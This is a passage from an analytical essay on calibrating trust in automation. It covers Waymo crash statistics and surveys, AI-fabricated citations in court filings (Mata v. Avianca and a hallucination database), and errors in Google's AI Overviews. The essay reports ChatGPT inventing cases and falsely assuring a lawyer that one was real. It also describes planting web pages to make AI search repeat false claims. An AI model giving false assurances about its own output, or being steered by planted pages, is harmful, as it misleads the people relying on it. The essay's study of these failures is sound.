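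The surveys support the first part of that claim for Uber but not for Cruise. AAA's figure went from 68% before the Cruise crash to 66% after it, according to Fronteras Desk's *Survey* (2024), a change well within the margin of error. The consumer research firm J.D. Power publishes a 100-point index of confidence in self-driving vehicles. The index had already declined to 37 in J.D. Power's *Stakes are High and Consumer Confidence is Fragile for Automated Vehicles* (2023), which came out too early in October to reflect the crash. It was 39 a year later, in J.D. Power's *Mobility Confidence Index Study* (2024). A yearly national survey could miss a brief drop in trust, or one confined to San Francisco, but neither series shows a lasting drop after the Cruise crash. The crash still ended Cruise's driverless service, so a publicized failure can remove a product from the road without changing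 national opinion much.

By 2025, the share of respondents in AAA's survey who feared self-driving cars had fallen to 61%, and the share who would trust one had risen from 9% to 13%, InsideEVs reported. But *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), based on a separate yearly survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, found that comfort with robotaxis (self-driving taxis) declined over those six years, while comfort with fully automated trains rose.

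### Waymo's crash record

Teoh and his co-authors work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund. Their study uses data from 2021 to 2024 to compare human drivers with Waymo's cars. Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

The main difficulty in comparing self-driving cars with human drivers was that companies had to tell the federal government about almost any contact, even a scraped undercarriage, while about half of human crashes are never reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 reports from Waymo, Cruise and other companies. Removing duplicates, incidents off public roads and events that weren't really crashes left 736. They then read the descriptions and judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 159 of these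 to the police. Of those 159, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without a human driver and had 1.28 crashes per million miles. That rate was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 on city roads other than freeways.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
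| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

Austin is the one exception, but that result is based on two crashes. With one fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been about half the human rate. The gap between Phoenix and San Francisco is more informative, because it shows that how much safer Waymo is than human drivers can differ considerably between two cities where it drives a lot.

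IIHS found that crashes that injured someone were 81% less common for Waymo than for human drivers. Waymo's own analysis of its first 56.7 million miles found a similar reduction of 79%, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The two results are not fully independent, since IIHS had to use mileage that Waymo supplied.

These numbers are uncertain, partly because deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective and companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the descriptions. Teoh and colleagues think their method was conservative, because the police were involved in only 68% of the crashes they had classed as reportable. But the police were also involved in 16% of the crashes they had left out, a much larger group. Counting every crash with police involvement would give about 180 crashes instead of 159. If the same correction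 applied to Waymo's driverless cars, their crash rate would be 64% lower than the human rate instead of 68%, so the conclusion would not change.

The type of road could matter more. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Waymo's cars may spend more time on slow streets, but nobody has published the mileage needed to adjust for that. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) calls it unexpected that a larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark. But we can't tell whether darkness makes the cars less safe without knowing how much they drive at night.

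Waymo's injury rate is also lower partly because 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside to be hurt. Doubling the rate to allow for this would still leave it below 40% of the human rate.

TechSpot also objects that the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating this average does not make a car "safe". The average is still a reasonable benchmark for a city council deciding whether to allow robotaxis, since the cars would share the road with all kinds of drivers. But a careful, sober driver deciding whether to take a Waymo needs a stricter comparison, which this study doesn't provide.

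The evidence on deaths is much weaker than that on injuries. Human drivers in these cities were involved in one fatal crash about every 45 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same record.

### Attitudes in 2026

Three national surveys from early 2026 found nearly the same level of comfort with riding in driverless cars. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, 23% would be at least somewhat comfortable riding in one and 43% would be "not at all" comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala, 2026) found that 24.7% of 8,567 adults would feel comfortable riding alone in one. *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (JD Power, 2026), a survey of 2,898 vehicle owners, put the share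 who would be comfortable at fewer than one in four. The United States may not be the most wary country. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that 73% of Britons were uneasy about driverless cars, the highest share of the eight.

People may dislike the idea of an empty driver's seat but still accept that the car is safe, so comfort ratings can't be compared with crash rates to calculate bias. *Rise of the Machines* (USC Schaeffer Center, 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison because its survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents covered safety from accidents. Nine percent rated autonomous vehicles such as Waymo's "safe" or "very safe" from accidents, compared with 12% for Uber and Lyft, 19% for the bus and 27% for private cars.

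These residents rated a Waymo about the same as a taxi with a human driver (the three-point gap was not statistically significant) and well below their own cars. In the same county, Waymo's crash rate had been 71% lower than human drivers'. Trust looks too low, even allowing for slower streets and the two-year-old data. Some residents may have been thinking about what other drivers would do around a Waymo, but that would not explain the lower rating, because other drivers endanger private cars too, and Waymo's crash rate already includes collisions that other drivers caused.

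Trust hasn't kept up with changes in the cars either, which was the second of Lee and See's tests. Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. JD Power's index rose from 37 in 2023 to 39 in 2024 and was still at 39 in 2026. In 2026, 58% of people could correctly identify what full automation means, up from 43% two years earlier, but this did not make them more confident.

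Lee and See's test of whether trust varies between tasks gives a mixed result. JD Power found that 54% had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food but only 31% trusted it to transport children. The car drives equally well on both trips, but a crash would be worse with children aboard. It is therefore reasonable to demand more of the car that carries them, but the answers don't show that people know where it drives better or worse. In the Los Angeles survey, respondents did distinguish between kinds of risk. Autonomous vehicles came last for safety from accidents but second, behind private cars, for safety from harassment or crime. Women accounted for almost all of the autonomous vehicles' advantage over Uber and Lyft on harassment and crime.

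Stated trust is also a poor measure of use. Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, while fear in AAA's surveys ended up higher than in 2021. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of the brand declined during 2026 while their willingness to consider using it rose. A person might resent robotaxis for blocking traffic or replacing drivers and still order one late at night. A service in a few cities can also grow very fast even if a small minority of people use it. Pew found that only 5% of adults had ever ridden in a driverless car, and Batur and Pendyala found about 7%.

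In the Pew survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. Watching a car drive well for twenty minutes probably reassures people, but those who were already comfortable were also more likely to take a ride. Pew asked each person only once, so its figures can't show how much each effect contributes to the gap. A short ride should reassure a passenger about jerky braking or confusion at a junction. But when crashes happen once in nearly 800,000 miles, even a car three times as dangerous would almost certainly complete the ride safely, so the ride gives almost no evidence about the risk of a crash.

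### Whether people distinguish between companies

Most of these surveys cover "self-driving" or "driverless" cars in general, so they can't show whether people trust one company more than another. This is a serious gap because Uber, Cruise, Tesla and Waymo built different systems and ran them differently. Indirect evidence suggests that people mix them together. After the 2018 crashes, Amitai Bin-Nun, of the energy group Securing America's Future Energy, told Morning Consult that the public tended to lump Uber's test car and Tesla's Autopilot together. In AAA's 2023 survey, 22% of Americans expected driver-support systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car without supervision, and nearly one in ten drivers thought they could buy a car that would drive itself while they slept.

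This resembles Longoni and colleagues' finding that people generalized less about benefits algorithms after reading that the systems had little in common. But knowing that Waymo is not Cruise may not be enough, because people also need some idea of which one crashes more, and they can't work that out from the published data. Between 2021 and 2024, Cruise had 41 crashes in driverless operation that a reasonable person might have reported, and Waymo had 64. Teoh and colleagues judged that the company's own car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22% of Cruise's crashes and 16% of Waymo's. But only Waymo publishes its full driverless mileage, so they could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise or any other company.

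IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes the same problem with the national data. If researchers can't rank the companies, the public can hardly be blamed for failing to. Applying Waymo's good record to every robotaxi is the same mistake as applying Uber's bad record to Waymo.

### Whether distrust was better founded in 2018

In a Smart Cities Dive article on reactions to the IIHS study, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, said these technologies should be judged on data from millions of miles and not on "a single viral video". This is good advice for Waymo in 2026, though it would have been worse advice in 2018.

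A single report is stronger evidence about a system that has had little use than about one that has been used a great deal. No self-driving test fleet had covered anything like 45 million miles when Herzberg died, so a fleet as safe as human drivers would probably not have killed anyone yet. If a company's cars have driven 3 million miles and are as safe as human drivers, the chance of at least one fatal crash is about 6%. If they are ten times as dangerous, it is about 48%. A death is therefore between seven and eight times as likely if the cars are the more dangerous kind, and a reader who had thought the two possibilities equally probable should now give that one a probability of 88%. Deaths of this kind nearly always make the news, so there is little need to guess how many go unreported.

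The calculation is too favourable to Uber in that its cars had a human on board whose job was to prevent such a crash. But it is too harsh as a measure of self-driving cars in general. A death in any company's fleet would have made headlines, so someone using the crash to judge the technology should count every company's miles, which weakens the evidence. Investigators also found a distracted safety driver and poor supervision, which are reasons to distrust Uber's test programme in particular. They are much weaker reasons to distrust Google's cars, which had crashed 64% less often than human drivers in a 2017 study that Teoh and colleagues cite, although those cars also carried test drivers.

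The fall in trust after Tempe may have been partly a correction. In January 2018, a third of Americans thought self-driving cars were safer than human drivers, though hardly anyone had ridden in one and no company had driven enough miles to show that its cars killed fewer people. After the crash, the share fell to 27%.

People can now learn far less from a report of a Waymo crash. Waymo's measured rate is more than one police-reportable crash per million miles, compared with about four at the human rate, so there will be many crashes to report either way. In 2026 the safety board opened an investigation after a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The case could reveal a specific flaw in how the cars behave near schools, which would matter a great deal to parents, but on its own it should barely change anyone's estimate of the overall crash rate.

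Some distrust is still reasonable. The IIHS data stop in December 2024 and exclude freeways, and Waymo has since recalled almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones. New cities could be more like San Francisco than Phoenix. Someone who refuses to ride in "a driverless car" may also be thinking of a company that has never published its mileage, and without that figure nobody can yet tell whether the distrust is too high or too low.

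## Fabricated citations in courts and official reports

Judges around the world have now dealt with more than 2,300 cases involving material that AI made up, most often a fabricated citation, which refers to a case, paper or quotation that does not exist. No one knows how many court filings people have prepared with AI, so no one can say how often it introduces such errors. Waymo, by contrast, publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers can calculate its crash rate.

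### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late. Judge P. Kevin Castel described what happened next in his 2023 sanctions ruling, *Mata v. Avianca*.

Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had about 30 years' experience, but mostly in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from press reports and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He told it to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing, then asked for supporting cases, which ChatGPT made up. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the brief on 1 March 2023 without reading any of the cases in it.

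Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases. Castel couldn't find several of them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. The lawyers who had cited the cases sent in excerpts that ChatGPT had written. One of them, from "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", named three real judges. The excerpt began as a claim over one man's death and turned into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The lawyers eventually admitted that six of the decisions did not exist.

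Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was real. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main legal databases. In May, Schwartz implied that this assurance had misled him. In June, he said he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the case was fake. Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith.

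In Mata v. Avianca, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. He wrote that the case would have looked quite different if they had admitted the mistake when Avianca first raised it. He also took the heavy publicity into account and thought these lawyers were unlikely to do it again.

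### How a language model invents a case

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. Legal citations follow a strict pattern of two parties, a volume number, an abbreviated title, a page, a court and a year. A model trained on thousands of them can fill in the pattern convincingly even if the case doesn't exist. When well-known cases address a question, the most likely text is often a real citation. Schwartz wanted federal rulings that supported an unusual argument, and there were probably few or none.

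Much of what ChatGPT gave him combined real details incorrectly. The docket number for Varghese belonged to another case. One citation had the name and volume number (516) of a real Supreme Court decision, Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines, but the wrong series of law reports, page, court and year.

*New sources of inaccuracy*, a commentary on AI errors, attributes them to probabilistic systems with no understanding of accuracy. A chatbot that can't look up a case confirms its own citation by the same probabilistic process that produced it, so asking it to check does little good.

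Many newer tools search a collection of documents and base their answers on what they find. This makes them less likely to invent a case, but they can still misquote or misread a real one.

### Who files fabricated citations

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting these cases in April 2025. He had noticed how little data there was and wanted to know whether the problem was real, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinations (plausible but false AI output), plus some in which AI use was only suspected. It leaves out allegations that no court addressed. Mata is the most famous early entry but not the first. A month before Castel's ruling, an Australian court had dismissed an appeal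 by a self-represented man who had cited fictitious authorities.

The software developer Willison (2025) noted 116 entries in May 2025, in a blog post also called *AI Hallucination Cases*. There were 1,455 a year later and 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and counted the American cases that involved lawyers.

| Year of decision | American cases involving a lawyer |
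|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 12 October | 361 |

More of the 1,492 American cases still involved people representing themselves (885, or 59%) than lawyers (587, or 39%). About 20 fell into neither group, including some where the error came from a judge, a prosecutor or an expert witness. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, isn't surprised that people turn to free or cheap AI in a country where most can't afford a lawyer.

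Britain has far fewer known cases. Barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* reached 100 cases in October 2026, some of them only suspected. Most of the errors in Britain in 2026 also came from people without legal qualifications, according to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

The worldwide quarterly count now seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end at about 200. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools.

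The recent figures will probably rise as he finds more decisions. Between 10 October and 23 November his total grew by 150, but only 117 cases belong to the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the added cases date from earlier quarters. Late additions could erase the drop between the second and third quarters, but a great many would be needed to erase the drop between the third and fourth.

### Why the count is not an error rate

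A case enters the database only if someone files a document prepared with AI, the document contains invented material, a judge or opponent notices it, the judge writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. The count can grow because any of these events becomes more common. The hypothetical figures below show how a database could grow tenfold while AI became four times as reliable.

| | First year | Later year |
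|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with AI | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share with invented material | 4% | 1% |
| Share of those that reach the database | 5% | 20% |
| Cases in the database | 20 | 200 |

In the American Bar Association's technology surveys, the share of lawyers who said they used AI rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024. But even if every lawyer had used it in 2025, the number of users would have grown little more than threefold, while American cases involving lawyers rose almost fifteenfold. Some lawyers may have used AI for more of their work. Detection probably improved too, since judges and opposing lawyers had learned what to look for and Charlotin had started looking for cases.

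The fall in 2026 is just as hard to interpret. Models may have improved, lawyers may have become more careful, or judges may have stopped bothering to write about a familiar problem. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported that Charlotin himself was getting tired of the work.

Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a proposal to make American courts report every AI-related sanction to a central office. This would give a better count of failures but wouldn't show how many AI-assisted filings were accurate.

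Researchers have come closer to measuring a rate of fabricated citations in science, where they can check every reference instead of waiting for someone to complain. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were invented. That is more than one in 755 of the 2025 references, because the 111 million also include references from earlier years. This share includes references that people found without AI, so it is also weak evidence of how often an AI tool invents one.

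### How reliable the tools are

Direct tests of the tools go out of date quickly. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented a citation, though some other models still did. They class the 2023 result as "expired", meaning the effect had shrunk to a fifth of its original size or less by September 2026. Invented answers in niche subjects had also become less common, but the decline was smaller. They remain a risk for lawyers, whose questions can depend on a few obscure decisions.

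The best-known test of specialist legal tools is also old. Magesh and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, released it in 2024 and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers, depending on the product. They counted answers that cited a real source for something it did not support, so these are not rates of invented cases. In June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* still stated in the present tense that such tools hallucinate at this rate. Anyone relying on that range would be judging today's products by two-year-old versions.

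Specialist tools still make mistakes that reach a judge. In United States v. Farris, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI assistant from the publisher of Westlaw. According to Vaquill, the appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers. One case doesn't show how often CoCounsel errs, but it is a good reason to check the output of even expensive tools.

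Court records also don't show how accurate lawyers believed their tools to be, so the database can't be used to distinguish overtrust from reliance without much trust. A lawyer who files an unchecked brief may be sure that every citation is right, or she may doubt the tool but rely on it anyway because of a deadline.

### Rules, sanctions and withdrawn rulings

After *Mata* and similar reports, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi drafted a rule requiring everyone who filed a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. The court dropped the rule after receiving 13 public comments, many of which argued that existing rules already required accuracy. Its chief judge, Jennifer Walker Elrod, recounts this in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026). Other courts have adopted rules of their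 own. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 state rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

The early rules can't have been based much on measured risk. Charlotin started counting two years after Mata, so judges who acted before then had mostly the famous cases to go on, and his figures still don't provide a rate. But the argument for requiring lawyers to verify citations doesn't depend much on the rate. Looking up a citation takes a few minutes, while an invented one can waste many hours for the client, the opponent and the court. Checking would be worthwhile even if only one citation in a hundred were false.

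A duty to disclose AI use is harder to defend. Disclosure may help a judge decide which filings to inspect, but it burdens careful users as much as careless ones, and it will help less as AI use becomes routine and nearly everyone has to disclose it. The American Bar Association's guidance to base the amount of checking on the tool and the task is more sensible in principle, but lawyers rarely have the current error rates they would need to follow it.

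Judges base penalties mainly on what the lawyers did. Vaquill found a payment of some kind in 158 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers and a professional sanction in 116. The median payment was $3,000, and the largest was about $110,000. In Fletcher, the lawyer Heather Hersh had filed a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and at first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases". The court fined her $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have faced a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. New York judges have not imposed big fines on people without lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Law that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention.

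Judges have made the same kind of mistake. In July 2025, federal judges Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. That October they told Senator Charles Grassley that their staff had used AI to help draft the rulings, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. The opposing lawyer and the judge can catch an invented case in a brief before it affects a decision, but one in a ruling takes effect at once, and other lawyers may cite it.

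### Deloitte's refund

Unlike court filings, consultants' reports have no opposing side with a reason to check the references. In 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its 440,000 Australian dollar fee for a report to the Australian government on the system that penalizes jobseekers who miss their obligations. The report cited academic work that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, an academic, spotted the problems after the government published it. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a generative AI model, and the department that commissioned the report said the recommendations had not changed.

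The refund is poor evidence about trust. A client can demand money back for defective work and still hire the same firm again. Figures on later contracts, or surveys of officials before and after the episode, would be needed to tell whether Deloitte lost business. The episode also seems to have done little to make its competitors more careful. In June 2026, Hale's *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* reported AI hallucinations in a publication by KPMG, another of the big four accounting firms.

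### Why the publicity did not stop the repetition

When the Mata story broke in 2023, Willison suspected it would spread widely and "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes. Two years later he called this naive. Elrod wrote in February 2026 that the problem had grown despite many news stories, training sessions and warnings from judges.

The publicity clearly didn't reach or change everyone, but it may still have prevented many errors. Lawyers who read about Mata and then checked their citations don't appear in Charlotin's database, so nobody can count them.

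People who represent themselves don't attend lawyers' training sessions, and many have no subscription to a legal database. Others who learned from Mata that ChatGPT invents cases could easily trust a search page or a spelling checker, not realizing that the lesson applies there too. In 2026 a senior prosecutor in England cited a nonexistent case to the High Court, and the Guardian understood that it came from an AI answer in a web search. Social Science Space lists Grammarly, which many people use just to proofread, among the tools named in Charlotin's database.

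Ignorance can't explain every case, though. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who led the AI subcommittee at a firm that had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff. When he learned that his filing contained nonexistent quotations, he removed the quotation marks but did not correct what he had said about the cases. Masnick's *ai hallucinations*, a collection of Techdirt blog posts, includes lawyers for an anti-pornography group who were caught citing fake cases in 2026 and then filed a corrected brief containing more fake cases. These lawyers knew about errors in their own filings, which is a far more specific warning than a news story about someone else's.

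A user who knows that AI sometimes invents citations still has to doubt a particular citation that looks exactly like a real one to act on that knowledge. If one citation in 100 is invented, leaving any single one unchecked feels safe. But at that rate, if errors occur independently, a brief with 20 citations has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99^20) of containing at least one fake. A lawyer who checks 50 citations has a 61% chance of finding nothing wrong, and may decide that checking is a waste of time. As models improve, checking turns up fewer errors, so people's own experience gives them less reason to keep checking.

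The famous case may also have taught lawyers to check for the wrong problem, citations to cases that don't exist. Elrod wrote that AI errors now often take the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* notes that a real case will pass a database search, and perhaps a quick skim, even if it doesn't support the lawyer's argument. Nearly all of Hersh's fabricated quotations were attributed to real cases, so confirming that each case existed would not have caught them.

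Schwartz looked up Varghese but couldn't find it. He told Castel he had assumed the case was unpublished or hard to access. Castel concluded that Schwartz had deliberately avoided learning the truth. If Schwartz was being honest, he trusted ChatGPT more than his own search.

Shay Elbaum's proposal, also in Lawyer Ex Machina, would require lawyers and people representing themselves to attach a copy of any unpublished case they cite, so the check would not rely on anyone feeling suspicious. Castel's order to produce copies in Mata worked in much the same way. The lawyers could supply only excerpts from ChatGPT, and anyone who read the opening of Varghese could see that it made no sense.

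## Wrong answers in AI search and AI news summaries

Courts expect lawyers to look up the cases they cite, but nobody expects someone who asks Google when a wrestler died to check the answer, and few people do. Some mistakes in AI search and AI news summaries have become famous anyway, and researchers have measured how often ordinary mistakes occur.

### Bard's telescope answer

In February 2023, Google advertised Bard, its new rival to ChatGPT, with a short animation on Twitter. In the ad, Bard is asked which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope to tell a nine-year-old about. It answers, among other things, that the telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but another telescope had done that in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by as much as 9% that day, and the company lost $100 billion in market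 value, according to RTÉ's *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard gets answer wrong*.

Investors had other bad news about Google besides the wrong answer. Google gave a presentation that day that didn't explain how or when Bard would become part of its search engine. The day before, Microsoft had shown a version of Bing with ChatGPT already built in. The error came to light just before Google's presentation, so even hourly share prices might not separate the effects of the two. A share price also reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so someone could think Bard was good and still sell because Microsoft seemed to be ahead. Few people had an opinion of Bard based on using it, because Google was only starting to let outside testers try it that week.

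Companies presumably pick good answers for their advertisements, so a mistake in one is more informative than a mistake that a critic went looking for. But Bard's error was better evidence of how carelessly Google had checked the advertisement than of how often Bard was wrong.

### How a search engine came to repeat a joke

In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews advised people to eat glue and rocks. To produce an overview, Google's ranking system finds web pages that match the query, and a language model summarizes them. Google designed the feature to show only information that the top results support, but this offers little protection when one of those pages is false or meant as a joke.

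Google said that practically nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread, and that hardly any page discussed the question seriously. It calls this kind of gap a data void. The satirical article on the geological software company's website was one of the few pages that addressed the question, and the overview repeated its advice. Fortune reported that another overview recommended running with scissors as exercise that could "improve your pores".

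Besides limiting satire and forum posts, Google changed when overviews appear. It got better at detecting nonsensical questions, stopped showing overviews for some kinds of query where they had not helped, and tightened its rules for health queries. It also said it aimed not to show overviews for breaking news. These measures can prevent many bad answers even if the model gets no better at recognizing jokes.

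*How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a 2026 New York Times article that the Miami Herald reprinted, shows that the underlying weakness remained. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post about an invented hot dog eating championship in South Dakota and put himself at the top of a list of tech journalists. A day later, Google named him the best hot-dog-eating tech journalist and cited his victory. Google responded to examples like this by saying that most of the searches were unrealistic. That is a fair objection for searches about hot dogs and rocks, but a company could use the same trick to promote itself on any subject that few other websites cover.

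### How accurate AI Overviews are

The startup Oumi got its accuracy figures of 85% and 91% by using SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of just over 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. Oumi ran each question through Google and saved any overview that appeared, along with the pages it cited. One AI model then compared the overview with the known answer. It checked only the fact that the question asked for, so an overview with other errors could still count as correct. A second model, Oumi's own, checked whether the cited pages supported every claim in the overview.

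| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers that the cited pages did not fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Answers both correct and fully supported | about 54% | 39% |

The 54% follows from the two figures above it. Between the two tests, Google switched to a newer model, and its answers became more accurate but harder to check. In response to a question about what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, an overview gave 1987 instead of 1986. It cited a Facebook post that didn't mention the date, a travel blog that was vague about it and a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

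Support from a source is a different thing from truth. By Oumi's method, the answer about eating rocks could have counted as fully supported.

The accuracy figures are more reliable than the figures for support. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors. Oumi replied that Google has made a corrected version, and that its models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. The support figures are weaker because Oumi could not see everything the model had read, so some "unsupported" claims may have come from text outside the passages it checked. Oumi also sells tools for detecting unsupported claims, and it describes checking only 25 accurate overviews by hand.

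Everyday accuracy could be higher than 91%, because the test questions were hard, or lower, because many real questions, including many about health, have no short, definite answer. Oumi did not break down its results by subject. It cites a Guardian report on misleading health advice in AI Overviews, but a collection of bad answers can't provide an error rate. Google's 2024 post gives no accuracy figure for health either. None of this evidence shows whether people trust AI Overviews too much on health, where mistakes could hurt them most.

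The New York Times article also reports that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That figure seems to come from applying the 9% error rate to all of Google's 5 trillion searches a year, which would give about 51 million an hour. But only 18% of searches produced an AI summary in a March 2025 sample from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. At that share, the figure would be about 9 million. The share may have grown since then, but reaching 51 million would require an AI summary on nearly every search.

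### Trust in the summaries and clicks on the links

People report moderate trust in AI search summaries. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports a survey of 5,153 adults in August 2025. Of those who had seen such summaries, 53% had at least some trust in them, but only 6% trusted them a lot. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, a survey of about 2,000 people in each of six countries, found that 50% of those who had seen AI search answers trusted them. In an American poll by YouGov in February 2025, about one in five considered AI summaries more trustworthy than ordinary search results, and 33% considered them less trustworthy.

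Comparing 53% with 91% doesn't show that people underrate AI Overviews, because the first figure is a share of people and the second is a share of answers. Someone who expects nine in ten answers to be right might report "some" trust, and so might someone who expects six in ten. A survey could measure calibration by asking people how many of the next ten answers they expect to be correct.

People's behavior is easier to measure. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, including 68,879 Google searches.

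| What people did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | not applicable |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

People seem to overstate how often they check sources. In the Reuters Institute survey, 33% of those who had seen AI answers said they always or often clicked the links. If a third of users clicked links in even half of the summaries they saw, and searched as often as everyone else, the overall click rate would be about 17%, far above Pew's 1%. The Reuters Institute considers its results broadly in line with tracking data, but differences between countries alone can't easily explain this gap. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through.

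Pew's comparison doesn't prove that the summaries caused the drop in clicks. Google is more likely to show a summary when the search is a question, and many questions need only a short answer. Pew also reran the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so some results pages may have changed by then. PPC Land reported that Google dismissed the study for using "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

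A missing click also doesn't prove that someone trusted the answer. The data analyst Stephen Punwasi wanted to know when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. He read in an overview that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, but a news article about the death appeared directly below it. If Punwasi had closed the page then, he would have looked the same in Pew's data as someone who believed the overview.

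### Whether the glue answer reduced trust or use

Google had opened AI Overviews to all American users only a week or two before the glue answer spread, so there was almost no earlier period to compare with. Pew's trust survey came 15 months later. A survey already under way, like the one running when Uber's car killed Elaine Herzberg, could have detected a brief fall in trust in Google or in AI search generally.

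The available figures suggest that use of AI search summaries is growing. Google's AI Overviews had 1.5 billion monthly users by July 2025, according to PPC Land. In a 2026 Pew survey reported by Search Engine Journal, six in ten American adults said they read AI summaries in search results. But Google puts the summaries at the top of the page, so their audience is growing more because of Google's decisions than because users trust them.

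Chatbots are a better test because people have to choose to open them. Across the Reuters Institute's six countries, the share of people using generative AI at least weekly rose from 18% in spring 2024 to 34% in summer 2025, and the share using it to get information rose from 11% to 24%. The glue answer didn't cause a lasting boycott of AI, though use might have grown even faster without it.

Google has the data to check whether people began to scroll past overviews, repeat their searches or open more websites in the days after the screenshots spread. It would have to compare the same kinds of search before and after, because it was also removing overviews from some results at the time, which could have changed users' behaviour even if their trust stayed the same.

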